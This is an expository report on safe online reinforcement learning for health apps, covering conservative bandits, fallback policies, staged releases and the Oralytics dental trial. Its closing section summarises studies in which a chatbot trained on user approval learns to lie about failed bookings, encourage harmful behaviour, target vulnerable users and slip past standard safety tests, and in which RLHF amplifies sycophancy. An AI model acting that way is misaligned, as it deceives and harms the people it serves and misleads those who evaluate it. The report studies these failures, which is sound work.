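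Pooling data across people reduces the average error but can harm unusual people. Suppose reminders help the average person by ten points, while one person's data show a loss of five. If that person's data get a weight of 26%, the combined estimate is a gain of about six points, so the app will mostly keep sending reminders. If the reminders do harm this person, pooling prolongs the harm. *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data*, an earlier paper on the same algorithm, does not resolve how to measure the risk to individuals.

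### Staying close to the baseline

Limits on probabilities don't limit the total loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, propose a rule that does. They imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The rule is

total expected reward up to step t ≥ (1 − a) × the baseline's expected total up to step t

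and it must hold at every step, not just at the end.

Let a be 0.05 and count the baseline's expected reward at each step as 1. If an untried action might yield nothing, the app can guarantee only t − 1 by step t when it makes its first trial there. The rule requires

t − 1 ≥ 0.95t, so t ≥ 20

The app must therefore follow the baseline for 19 steps and can make its first trial at step 20, on the evening of day 10. If evidence guarantees that the action yields at least 80% of the baseline, the condition becomes

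(t − 1) + 0.8 ≥ 0.95t, so t ≥ 4

and the first trial can take place on the evening of day 2.

If the guarantee is false, the total can fall below the required level. Suppose the 80% figure came from a simulator and the action really yields half as much as the baseline. After three baseline steps and one trial, the expected total is 3.5, below the required 3.8. If the app kept relying on the simulator and tried the action at every fourth decision, people would get 87.5% of the baseline's total instead of 95%.

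Conservative UCB (*upper confidence bound*), an algorithm proposed by Wu and colleagues, bases its guarantees on real responses. At each step it considers the action with the highest plausible reward. It adds up the lowest plausible rewards of this action and every action it has taken so far. If the sum satisfies the rule, it takes the new action, and otherwise it follows the baseline. The protection holds with a chosen probability, as long as each action's average reward doesn't change. If people tire of the messages, the confidence intervals can be wrong.

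These intervals require a lot of data. Suppose the baseline succeeds 55% of the time and the new action 60%. With the paper's simplest intervals, adapted to yes-or-no outcomes at 95% confidence, the new action's lowest plausible success rate stays at zero for the first 15 trials and is only 31% after 100. The rule stops restricting the app after roughly 600 trials and 1,300 baseline decisions, about as many decisions as 14 people make in 70 days. An app that learned separately for each person could try the new action only seven times in a whole stay.

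The extra regret is proportional to 1/a, so it doubles when the permitted loss is halved. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In simulations with a permitted loss of 10%, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the same algorithm without the rule. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the rule to the rewards people actually receive instead of the expected ones. Under that stricter version, a run of bad luck can also stop exploration.

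A single budget for everyone, like a regret total, doesn't show who bears the loss. If 100 people would each complete 77 sessions under the baseline, a 5% budget allows a loss of 385 sessions. The app could take about four from each person or all 77 from each of five people. It is better to share the evidence but give each person a separate budget, which limits anyone's expected loss to about four sessions. Even this fails if an action is much worse for someone than for the average person who supplied the evidence.

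### Falling back on a cautious policy

Conservative UCB also ignores how one action changes later responses. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, ICLR 2026) deals with sequences of decisions. Its algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), measures harm separately from reward. Each step can add harm, and the expected total over an episode must stay within a budget. For the knee app, an episode could be one person's time using the app, and the harm could be the number of reminders the person marks as annoying, with a budget of five.

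1. The team supplies a cautious *prior policy*, obtained from past records or a simulator. It must stay within the budget under every model of the environment that the team considers plausible. For the knee app, it might send one reminder each morning.
2. An exploring policy proposes an action. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the prior policy to the end.
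3. If the sum is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise it takes the prior policy's action.
4. After the episode, SOOPER refits its model to all the data.
5. It trains a new exploring policy inside the model, with a bonus for reaching situations where the model is uncertain. A simulated run ends as soon as step 3 would call on the prior policy, and the run then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would still earn.
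6. The cycle repeats with the new policy.

Suppose someone has marked three reminders as annoying, and the morning policy would probably add one more by the end. An extra reminder tonight adds an expected 0.3, and the allowance for the model's uncertainty is 0.5. The sum is 4.8, so the app may send it. If the person had already marked four, the sum would be 5.8 and the app would follow the morning policy. (This leaves out discounting, which the paper applies to later costs.)

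Because of the ending in step 5, the exploring policy benefits from avoiding the prior policy only where it can collect more reward within the budget. As the model improves, SOOPER allows less for uncertainty and uses the prior policy less often.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, with high probability the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The total regret also grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Some earlier methods with safety guarantees explored first and pursued rewards only afterwards, so they could perform very badly while exploring.

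The first experiments used five simulated control tasks, such as driving and walking, in which the prior policy came from a simulator with different physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five and earned at least as much reward as any rival that also stayed within it. It also worked with camera images, and with a prior policy trained on two million recorded steps. The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled car to drive around three tyres to a goal. In five repetitions, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within the limit throughout.

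None of these tests involved people, and several of the assumptions are doubtful for them. The proof treats every episode as a new run of the same system. That is reasonable for one car on one track, but each new person is a different system, and a model learned from 20 people may be wrong about the next. Wendl and colleagues describe learning from a single continuous run, without resets, as an open problem. The proof also assumes that responses change gradually as the situation changes, with a known limit on how fast, which would not hold for someone who tolerates six reminders and deletes the app after the seventh.

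The assumption about the prior policy may be the weakest. It requires the prior policy's future cost to be no higher than the best permitted policy's from every situation, including those that exploration creates. One morning reminder may be harmless to a new user but make someone delete the app after a week of extra messages, and by then it is too late to return to the prior policy.

The estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, and Young proved that this disagreement can disappear while the uncertainty remains. Because the guarantee covers expected cost, an unlucky person's cost can still exceed the budget. Even so, a team could use steps 2 and 3 as a precaution, without relying on the proof, by keeping a running account for each person and having a cautious policy to fall back on.

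### When a safe start goes wrong

A team may instead take a policy trained for safety on past records and simply continue training it online. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* that this often works badly. *Marvel* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of that work, gives an example in which a simulated ball should circle quickly without leaving a safe zone. The pretrained policy stayed far below the cost limit but hardly improved, and it did worse than a policy trained from scratch.

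One cause is wrong value estimates. Offline training deliberately raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. Most of the recorded actions had no cost, so the policy treated familiar actions as safe and unfamiliar ones as dangerous, and kept to the familiar ones. In the ball task, the estimated rewards also tended to rank recorded situations in the wrong order. Their rank correlation with the real results was −0.39, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

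The other cause is the weight on safety. Many algorithms maximise

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and raise the weight λ when the cost exceeds the limit. In the ball task, one offline method ended with a λ of about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. With a weight of 1,500, an action that gains one unit of reward isn't worth taking if it adds more than 0.0007 units of cost. With 0.65, it is worth up to 1.5 units. Starting from zero is no solution, because the policy then breaks the limit for a long time before λ has grown enough.

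The repair has two parts. Before going online, the system re-estimates the pretrained policy's values from the same records without the offline penalty. This raised the correlation in the ball task from −0.39 to 0.83. In a simulated car task, however, the correlation stayed slightly negative for randomly chosen starting situations, so the repair is less reliable where records are sparse. Once online, the system adjusts λ according to how far the cost is above the limit, how much excess has built up and how fast the cost is changing. It makes large adjustments when the excess is large and small ones near the limit.

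Across ten simulated tasks, the repaired method matched or beat the alternatives, and in some it found a good policy in fewer than 15 updates, each with three new episodes. But costs often spiked at the start, because the repair encourages the policy to try promising actions with uncertain costs. In the knee app, the first few dozen people would face those higher costs. Too much caution may be better for them than too much risk. A team that uses the repair should therefore add a hard limit such as SOOPER's.

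### Asking a person first

The app could also ask a physiotherapist to approve risky actions. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach with Atari video games. A person watched the learning program for four hours and blocked catastrophic moves. A second program then learned to imitate the person's blocking and took over. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the blocking prevented all of them without slowing the learning. Saunders and colleagues calculated that more complex environments would require an unmanageable amount of human labour.

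Supervision time is the number of judgements multiplied by the time each one takes. In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), the only danger was an obstacle, so a judgement took about 0.1 seconds and the supervision lasted three to five hours. To keep it short, the researchers sometimes started the program near the obstacle and hid the penalties for hitting it, so that dangerous examples came up more often. Doing this with patients would be unacceptable, but a physiotherapist could judge invented cases instead.

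For 100 people in the knee app, reviewing all 14,000 decisions at 30 seconds each would take about 117 hours. Reviewing only the riskiest 5%, such as reminders after someone has reported pain, would take about six hours, but any harmful action outside that 5% would go ahead without review.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose 1% of the 14,000 proposals are harmful, and the reviewer blocks 90% of these and 5% of the harmless ones. Fourteen harmful proposals get through, and about 690 of the 820 blocked proposals are harmless. The app never learns which blocked proposals were harmless, and a program that imitates the reviewer will repeat the mistakes. A reviewer who judges each reminder separately can also miss harm that builds up over weeks, so the reviewer should also see the person's recent history.

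### Releasing in stages

Any of these limits can fail in ways nobody foresaw, so the team should increase the number of people exposed gradually. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) notes that companies' guidelines for such releases are often improvised and qualitative. It proposes setting one risk budget for the whole release and having an algorithm adjust the release as results arrive. If the team sets this budget at 66 lost successes, the limit from the earlier exploration budget, and the volunteers lose ten, 56 remain for all later groups combined.

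The first stage can be *shadow running*, in which everyone receives the baseline while the new system records what it would have done. This exposes software errors and excessive messaging without affecting anyone, but it can't show how people would respond to the new system's actions.

| Stage | People | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 100 people for two weeks, all on the baseline | None of the 2,800 proposed decisions breaks a limit; the fallback works when staff switch off the data |
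| Volunteers | 30 people on the new policy and 30 on the baseline for 70 days, with daily checks by staff | No serious harm with a plausible link to the app; nobody exceeds a personal limit; no clear excess of people leaving |
| Wider group | 300 people on each policy, including people who would not have volunteered | The lower confidence limit for the new policy is above 95% of the baseline; no group shows a serious loss |
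| General use | Everyone else, with a small random group still on the baseline | The team continues only while the comparison stays acceptable |

The group sizes determine what each stage can rule out. If none of 2,800 decisions breaks a limit, the true rate of violations is probably below about 0.1%. As in the simulator pilot, 30 people are too few to rule out rare injuries, and even if none of 300 people is injured, a true injury rate of 1% remains plausible. The wider group's condition on results is strict. If people's completion rates vary by about 20 percentage points, the new policy has to do roughly as well as the baseline in the sample to pass.

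Before it sees any results, the team should set these conditions and decide what to do if the evidence is unclear. Otherwise it may keep extending a stage until the policy passes by luck. An online algorithm keeps changing the policy, so the one that passed with the volunteers may not be the one that reaches the wider group. The team can freeze the policy during each stage, or it can approve the algorithm together with its limits, in which case it must check every update.

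## A deployment from start to finish: the Oralytics dental trial

Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, went through the whole sequence, from old records to a simulator, a pilot and online learning within limits. Its users are at risk of dental disease and receive an electric toothbrush with sensors. An hour before each person's usual morning and evening brushing times, an algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. The prompt may contain a question, a comment on the person's recent brushing, or news that they have won a gift for themselves or their favourite charity. The outcome is the number of seconds the person then brushes, minus any seconds of pressing too hard, up to 180.

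### Inventing the effect of a prompt

*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier studies that supplied data. ROBAS 2, the 32-person study mentioned earlier, recorded only how long people brushed. ROBAS 3 followed 31 people for 90 days with the same sensors as Oralytics. Its participants skipped 53% of their brushing sessions and averaged 63 seconds per session, counting skipped sessions as zero. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* points out that they may not have been typical patients, because the study's main purpose was to test the equipment. Neither study sent prompts.

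The team fitted a separate model to each of the 31 people in ROBAS 3. Each model predicts whether the person brushes and, if so, for how long, based on things like the time of day and recent brushing. Each simulated trial drew 70 people from these 31, with repeats.

The team set the missing effect of a prompt by measuring how strongly ordinary influences such as the time of day affected brushing, then scaling those effects down to an eighth or a quarter of their size. A prompt then added about 8 or 9 seconds in the weaker version and 14 to 19 in the stronger one, which matched what experts expected. The experts also chose the direction of each influence, so that prompts would work better in the evening, at weekends, early in the study and on people who had brushed badly the day before.

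Simulated people could also tire of prompts. If someone had received prompts on more than about 80% of recent occasions, or more than half for a good brusher, later prompts lost 20%, 50% or all of their effect, depending on the variant of the simulator. The effect recovered if the app sent fewer prompts for a week. The twelve variants combined two effect sizes, three degrees of tiring, and brushing habits that either did or didn't drift over the 70 days. Prompts couldn't make brushing worse in any variant, because the simulator replaced negative effects with zero.

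The team ran each of eight candidate algorithms through 100 simulated trials per variant. They also tested how long the chosen algorithm should wait before using what it had learned.

| Design choice | Difference in average brushing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone, or one per person | One model better by 0.2 to 1.3 seconds, in all variants | One model |
| Daily or weekly updates | Less than half a second | Weekly, to simplify the later analysis |
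| Sharp or gradual change in the chance of a prompt as its predicted benefit grows | Less than half a second | Gradual, for more statistical power |
| Start using the results after 5 or 15 people have joined | Less than 0.2 seconds | 15 |

The team could therefore use the simulator to settle only the first question, where the options differed by about a second of brushing. On the other questions, they could choose on other grounds with little loss. Trella and colleagues also write that the shared model did better for people in the bottom quarter in every variant, but their published results contain three exceptions in 48 comparisons, all small enough to be due to chance.

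### The pilot and the prior

In earlier simulations, Trella and colleagues used ROBAS 2 to build both the simulator and the algorithm's prior. The algorithms did well with hardly any learning because their priors were based on the same people they were tested on. The final design avoided this by using ROBAS 3 for the simulator and a pilot for the prior.

Trella and colleagues report that the pilot began in spring 2023 with ten people. The team had 35 days of data from nine of them. They fitted a model to each person's responses and averaged the results. For a morning prompt, with recent brushing and prompting at middling levels, the model estimated that:

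- a prompt reduced brushing by 57.3 seconds if the person hadn't opened the app the day before;
- having opened the app improved the effect of a prompt by 52.5 seconds.

The team called the negative effect "nonsensical", because a prompt should either help or do nothing, so they replaced the first figure with zero and kept the second. Under the prior, the expected effect of a prompt was therefore zero for people who hadn't opened the app and a gain of about 53 seconds for people who had. But the pilot's estimate for people who had opened it was −57.3 + 52.5, a loss of about 5 seconds.

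The team reasonably distrusted the first figure, because nine people with 70 decisions each can't reliably support a model with 15 parameters per person, and it is hard to believe that a notification reduces brushing by almost a minute. But the two figures depend on each other. Three of the nine people opened the app on at least 94% of days, so their data contain almost no prompts that followed a day when they hadn't opened it. The model can estimate the sum of the two figures for these people much better than either one alone. The team discarded one figure and kept the other, which turned an effect close to zero into a large benefit. Setting both to zero would have been safer.

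The pilot also influenced the reward. To discourage excessive prompting, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the brushing time when it sends a prompt to someone who has recently had many. The pilot suggested that people didn't tire of prompts, but the team doubted its results, so they lowered the penalties without removing them. The final penalties were 80 seconds for a good brusher who had received prompts more than half the time, and 40 seconds for anyone who had received them more than 80% of the time.

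The prior mattered most for the first participants. The algorithm collected data but made its choices from the prior alone until the first weekly update after the 15th person started, which the team expected about five weeks into the trial. By the team's formulas, it would have sent a prompt about two-thirds of the time to people who had opened the app the day before and just under half the time to others. After that update, the error could fade quickly, because the prior counted as much as roughly 50 decisions for the figure set to zero and 5 for the other, while the first five weeks would supply several hundred.

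### The main trial and its faults

The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The team enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles, about five every two weeks, and each took part for 70 days. The algorithm used Thompson sampling but kept the chance of sending a prompt between 20% and 80%. Every Sunday, it updated a single model using all participants' data. Gradual enrolment limited how many people an early mistake could affect. An engineering fault corrupted the data of seven participants, which left 72 people and 10,080 decisions for the analysis.

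The phone could collect new decisions only when the participant opened the app. Every morning, the system prepared a schedule for the rest of the participant's time in the trial, so that someone who never opened the app again would still get prompts. It based that day's two decisions on current data and those for the next two weeks on the last known brushing record. For later days, it chose at random, with a 50% chance of sending each prompt.

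This schedule was also the first of three fallbacks described in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, and the team needed all three. If a phone didn't receive a new schedule, it used the last one. If the system couldn't construct a schedule, it tossed a coin for every decision. If data arrived damaged or late, the system stored them but left them out of the updates.

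| Date | Fault | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Database could not be read | 1 | Coin toss |
| 16–17 November | Algorithm's server went down | 23 | Last schedule on the phone |
| 17 November | Database could not be read | 1 | Coin toss |
| 25–30 November | App-use data missing | 1 | Data left out of updates |
| 15–16 December | App-use data missing | 1 | Data left out of updates |
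| 24–25 January 2024 | Algorithm's server went down | 24 | Last schedule on the phone |
| 21 February | Database could not be read | 5 | Coin toss |

Together these faults affected 109 person-days, about 2% of the trial. With the fallbacks in place, the team also did not have to rush changes to the algorithm during a registered trial. Such changes would have made the results harder to interpret.

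Early in the trial, staff found a fault that the automatic checks and fallbacks had missed. Their dashboard showed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the central server hadn't waited long enough for all the schedules and had sent some phones blank ones. Those phones apparently treated the blank schedule as a new one, so they didn't fall back on the old one. The engineers fixed the fault on the next business day.

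### Ranking problems by severity

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the system for handling such faults. Before the trial, the team lists possible problems and gives each one a colour.

- **Red** problems harm participants' experience or make the data useless, for example if someone gets far too many prompts. The team must fix them at once.
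- **Yellow** problems stop the algorithm from learning or from choosing actions properly, while participants still receive a reasonable service. An automatic email alerts the engineers, who have more time to respond.
- **Green** problems need only a written record, so that analysts can allow for them later.

A good fallback can turn a red problem into a yellow one. For example, when the server went down, people would have received no prompts if they hadn't had schedules on their phones. Staff also checked the number of prompts by hand and never found an unreasonable number caused by the algorithm. Seven participants' data were corrupted, which seems to meet the definition of a red problem, although the trial paper's list of faults doesn't include it.

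The same authors describe a second completed trial, of MiWaves, an app that aims to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. The trial ran from March to May 2024 and recruited 122 people through social media, each of whom took part for 30 days. The algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a message and updated its policy daily. Its reward was engagement with the app and its messages, not a reduction in cannabis use. The MiWaves team had more time to prepare and could learn from Oralytics, so they automated the checks on the number of messages.

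The team still ran into faults that nobody had foreseen. The server ran out of memory twice. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm didn't receive the update, so its list of participants no longer matched the real one and one participant got the decision meant for another. The team classed this mix-up as yellow, which is defensible for a motivational message, but if the app had been choosing drug doses, it would have been as serious as any fault on the team's list.

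The ranking covers software faults. Trella and colleagues explicitly exclude bad starting values and population changes from their definition of a yellow problem, so the system would not have flagged the questionable prior. It also would not have raised an alarm if a participant found an ordinary number of prompts distressing.

### What the algorithm learned

After the trial, the team built a new simulator from the 72 participants' data and reran the trial in it 500 times. People brushed for an average of 69.72 seconds per session with one shared model and 69.38 seconds with a separate model for each person. This difference is too large to be chance in the simulation, but it is only a third of a second. For people at the 25th percentile, the difference was 0.03 seconds, well within chance. Sharing data was harmless on average and saved the team from fitting 72 noisy models, but it hardly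 changed brushing times.

A harder problem was to tell whether the algorithm had learned anything. Its estimates moved during the trial, but they would have moved even if prompts had no effect, because both people's brushing and the choice of actions involve chance. The team tested this by *resampling*:

1. Choose a situation, such as an evening after a week of poor brushing.
2. Change the new simulator so that prompts have no effect in that situation.
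3. Run the whole trial 500 times in the changed simulator, with the algorithm learning as before.
4. Compare the estimates from the real trial with those from the 500 simulated ones.

If the real estimates moved further than almost all the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The team examined 16 situations and highlighted three.

| Situation | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Result of the test |
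|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing, prompts 20% of the time, app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Probably real |
| Morning, nearly ideal brushing, prompts 45% of the time, app opened the day before | A prompt does not help | Probably real |
| Morning, poor brushing, prompts 45% of the time, app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Probably chance |

The third case is the most useful warning because a rising curve looks like learning, and without the test the team might have built it into the next version. The evidence for the other two is moderate. With 16 situations, one or two may stand out by luck, and the paper compares plots instead of calculating an error rate for all 16 together. The algorithm's estimates also include the penalty for frequent prompts, so "does not help" doesn't necessarily mean that people brushed less.

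Both of the better-supported conclusions go against the prior, in which prompts were expected to work only on people who had opened the app. They fit the experts' guesses, used in the simulator, that prompts work better in the evening and on people who brush poorly. The two situations differ in every feature, so comparing them can't identify which feature was responsible.

None of this is evidence that Oralytics improves health, because every participant received the app and there was no comparison group. Analysts can still use the random choice of prompts to estimate how a prompt changes the next brushing session, which was the trial's planned primary analysis. When the trial paper appeared, that analysis was still to come, and the team expected to begin the second phase, a randomised controlled trial, in spring 2025.

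### Whether learning online was worth it

The first simulator was reasonably accurate on the questions it could address. Its variants predicted averages of 64 to 75 seconds for the final algorithm, and the real average was about 69. It also predicted that a shared model would do slightly better. The second simulator supported this, though the first had overestimated the benefit for poor brushers. The second simulator isn't fully independent evidence, because both simulators rule out any prompt that makes brushing worse and would therefore miss that kind of harm.

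Only a deployment with real people could show whether prompts helped at all, and in which situations. It was also the only way to discover the blank schedules and another fault, which appeared once so many participants had joined that their data requests exceeded the server's limit.

It is less clear that the algorithm had to adapt during the trial. In the first simulator, a prompt never did immediate harm, so the only reason to withhold one was to keep people from tiring of prompts. A fixed rule could do that too, for example by prompting good brushers on half of all occasions and everyone else on 80%. The team could have compared such a rule with the learning algorithms without involving patients, but all eight published candidates were learning algorithms. If the fixed rule had done as well, the trial could have sent prompts at random with a constant probability, as the first HeartSteps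 trial did. It would still have produced data on when prompts work, and the prompts to the first 15 participants would not have depended on a doubtful prior.

There is therefore a strong case for randomising prompts, but the benefit of adapting them while people took part remains unproven. The burden on participants was probably small, since an unneeded prompt is only a notification, but a team with riskier actions would need better evidence.

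A trial that compared the learning algorithm with a fixed rule would have to be large. The spread in the second simulator suggests that people's average brushing times have a standard deviation of about 40 seconds. With 70 people per group, a trial would reliably detect only differences of about 19 seconds or more. Detecting a 5-second difference would take about 1,000 people per group, although adjusting for each person's earlier brushing would reduce that number.

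A cheaper first step is to reanalyze the existing records. The algorithm gave both actions a chance of at least 20% at every decision, so analysts can reweight the records to estimate how a fixed rule would have changed the next brushing session, with no record weighted above five. They could check, at least for immediate effects, whether prompting only in the evening after poor brushing would have done as well as the algorithm.

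## When people change, leave or are influenced

The fault checks in Oralytics monitored its software. A system can begin to harm people after release even if its software works perfectly. People may leave or respond differently than before, and the system may learn to win their approval without helping them.

### People who leave

Suppose that people do their knee exercises on 50% of occasions under the baseline, and that a new policy sends more reminders. Among people who keep the app, the rate rises to 60%. But 30% of people delete it, and they then exercise only 20% of the time. The app's records show 60%, because they cover only those who stayed. The rate for everyone who started is

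0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

The new policy is two points worse than the baseline but looks ten points better. An algorithm that keeps learning from these records will increase the harm, because the 60% figure will lead it to send even more reminders.

To detect the loss, the team has to count everyone who started, compare the number who left with the number who left a random group on the baseline, and find out how the leavers are doing. The app can't observe them, so someone has to phone or write to them. In this example, the new policy does worse than the baseline if leavers exercise less than about 27% of the time. If 100 randomly chosen leavers each report on one occasion and 20 of them exercised, the 95% interval is about 12–28%, which still includes 27%. With 200 leavers and the same share exercising, the interval is about 14–26%, which is below the threshold. People who have given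 up may also be less willing to answer, so the worst-case check for missing outcomes applies here.

A prompt can make people more likely to open an app soon afterwards without visibly changing how long they keep using it. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) studied Drink Less, a British app for people who want to reduce their drinking. Each evening for 30 days, the app decided at random whether to notify each of 350 new users. A notification made them 3.5 times as likely to open the app within the hour. A second group received the same message every morning, and a third received no notifications. The time to disengagement, defined as seven days in a row without opening the app, did not differ significantly between the three groups.

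This is weak evidence that notifications don't drive people away. The researchers wanted 400 people in each comparison group but got 121 and 98. About two times in three, a trial with groups that small would fail to detect a ten-percentage-point difference in the share of people who leave. A raw count of leavers would have been even less informative, because many people leave such apps anyway. According to the trial's protocol, *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App*, half of 19,233 earlier users had disengaged 22 days after downloading the app.

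Designers can also include leaving in the learning problem. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, judge a policy by the total clicks it gets from each user before that user leaves. In one of their examples, the best policy starts by recommending one category of article and switches to the other around the seventh article. The users who remain by then are slightly more likely to prefer the second category. A health app's results can likewise change because the mix of users has changed, even if nobody responds differently. Counting interactions would be the wrong goal for the knee app, though, because someone who deletes it after recovering is a success.

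When people show signs of leaving an app, such as dismissing reminders unread or not opening it for several days, the usual response is to send them fewer reminders. The app in *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* considers sending at most one notification a day and skips more days for inactive users than for active ones. This is sensible, but the app then collects the least evidence about the people it is most likely to lose.

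### People who change

In the first HeartSteps trial, a suggestion initially added 167 steps over the next half hour, but the average over six weeks was only 35. A warm start based on the first few days would therefore have overestimated the average effect almost fivefold. Effects don't always fade. Bell and colleagues found no significant decline over 30 days, although they had too few people to test this well. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage* reports a trial of a stress-management app in which daily notifications did not seem to put people off, but some participants found the content repetitive.

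The simplest remedy is to give old data less weight. A *sliding window* drops records older than a set age, while *exponential discounting* multiplies every record's weight by a fixed factor each week. Suppose people have used the knee app for ten weeks and received reminders on half of all occasions. Three weeks ago, the success rate after a reminder fell suddenly from 60% to 50%. The table shows how far the estimated rate is still too high and how noisy the estimate is, both in percentage points.

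| Weight kept each week | Estimate too high by | Standard error, 100 people pooled | Standard error, one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 10.9 |

With pooled data, halving the weights each week removes most of the error and loses little precision. An app that learns separately for each person loses much more precision, so it explores more on that person. If discounting reduces the evidence from 100 occasions per action to ten, Thompson sampling in the earlier example withholds the better action a third of the time instead of 8%. Over 70 days, the person misses about three and a half sessions as a result.

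A *drift test* compares recent responses with earlier ones, so the team can keep using old data until responses change. It should track the effect of a reminder rather than the overall success rate, because a wet month may reduce exercise equally with and without reminders. To measure that effect, the app must keep withholding some reminders. If reminders still raise the chance of exercising by ten percentage points, withholding 10% of them from 100 people loses 14 exercise sessions a week in total. The standard error of the estimated effect after a week is still 4.4 points. If the effect fell from ten points to five, the team would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the drop with a month of data.

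After a change, the app needs new evidence about actions it had almost abandoned. Withholding 50% of reminders instead of 10% for two weeks would reduce the standard error from 3.1 points to 1.9. If nothing had changed, the 100 people would complete 112 fewer sessions in total because of the extra exploration.

Renewed exploration matters especially when people have grown tired of an action, because they may recover. An app that only discounts old data may drop reminders once they stop working and then, like the greedy app, never discover that they would work again. Li and colleagues instead model each action's fatigue and recovery explicitly, as *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) did earlier. But they assume that the designers know the equation for how fatigue builds up and fades, which nobody knows for knee reminders.

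The policy itself can change how people respond. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how people who use Google's search engine become more or less inclined to look at its advertisements. The company's summary of the same work, *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes this to the quality of the advertisements people have already seen or clicked. After a trial, a team can look for such changes by giving both groups the same policy. If the people who used to get many reminders now respond less than the others, the earlier policy has probably made them less responsive.

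To measure the combined effect of many updates, a team needs a *holdout group* that receives none of them. Collis's *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* describes such a group at Facebook. If the updates are good, members of a holdout group miss the benefit. In the knee app, if the updated policy were ten points better than the baseline, each member would do 14 fewer sessions in 70 days than under the updated policy.

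### Learning to please people

The cooking agent that steered its partner towards better soups shows that a system can influence people for the better, but the same ability can harm them if the reward is their approval.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained it to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the approved ones, then ran the next round with the new version. They created four settings:

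- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about a harmful step, such as trying cigarettes, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them took it.
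- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would approve of harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful replies, while it treated almost everyone else properly. This is easy to miss in average results. If 2% of people fell from a 50% success rate to zero, the overall rate would drop by only one percentage point. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none of these users.

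Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the training, and they showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, however, the trained model then subtly discouraged users instead of lying to them, which is harder to detect.

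These are early results, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users approve of bad replies. They concede that some of this feedback was unrealistic and that they ran no experiments with real users. The study shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit vulnerable people, if such people exist and reveal their vulnerability. It does not measure how many real users would reward such treatment. The descriptions of the vulnerable users often hinted that they were gullible, but the effect persisted without these hints.

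Later work suggests that ordinary human ratings push less strongly in this direction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines *sycophancy*, defined as agreeing with people when they need correction. In three collections of human judgments, people preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Agreement was often appropriate in these cases. For mistaken moral claims, however, the gap varied greatly with who gave the ratings. It was 23.4 points in a collection of votes from ordinary chatbot users and −2.3 in one from annotators chosen for their diverse values.

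A weak preference can produce a large change in a chatbot's behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a common form of training that maximises a learned reward while penalising departures from the original model. In the ideal solution, a reward advantage of r multiplies the odds of a reply by exp(r/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If people prefer an agreeable reply 55% of the time, the usual model of preferences gives r = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the chatbot agreed 20% of the time before training, β = 1 raises this to 23%, while β = 0.1 raises it to 65%. Real training is messier, but the calculation shows why a team has to test the trained system as well as the ratings.

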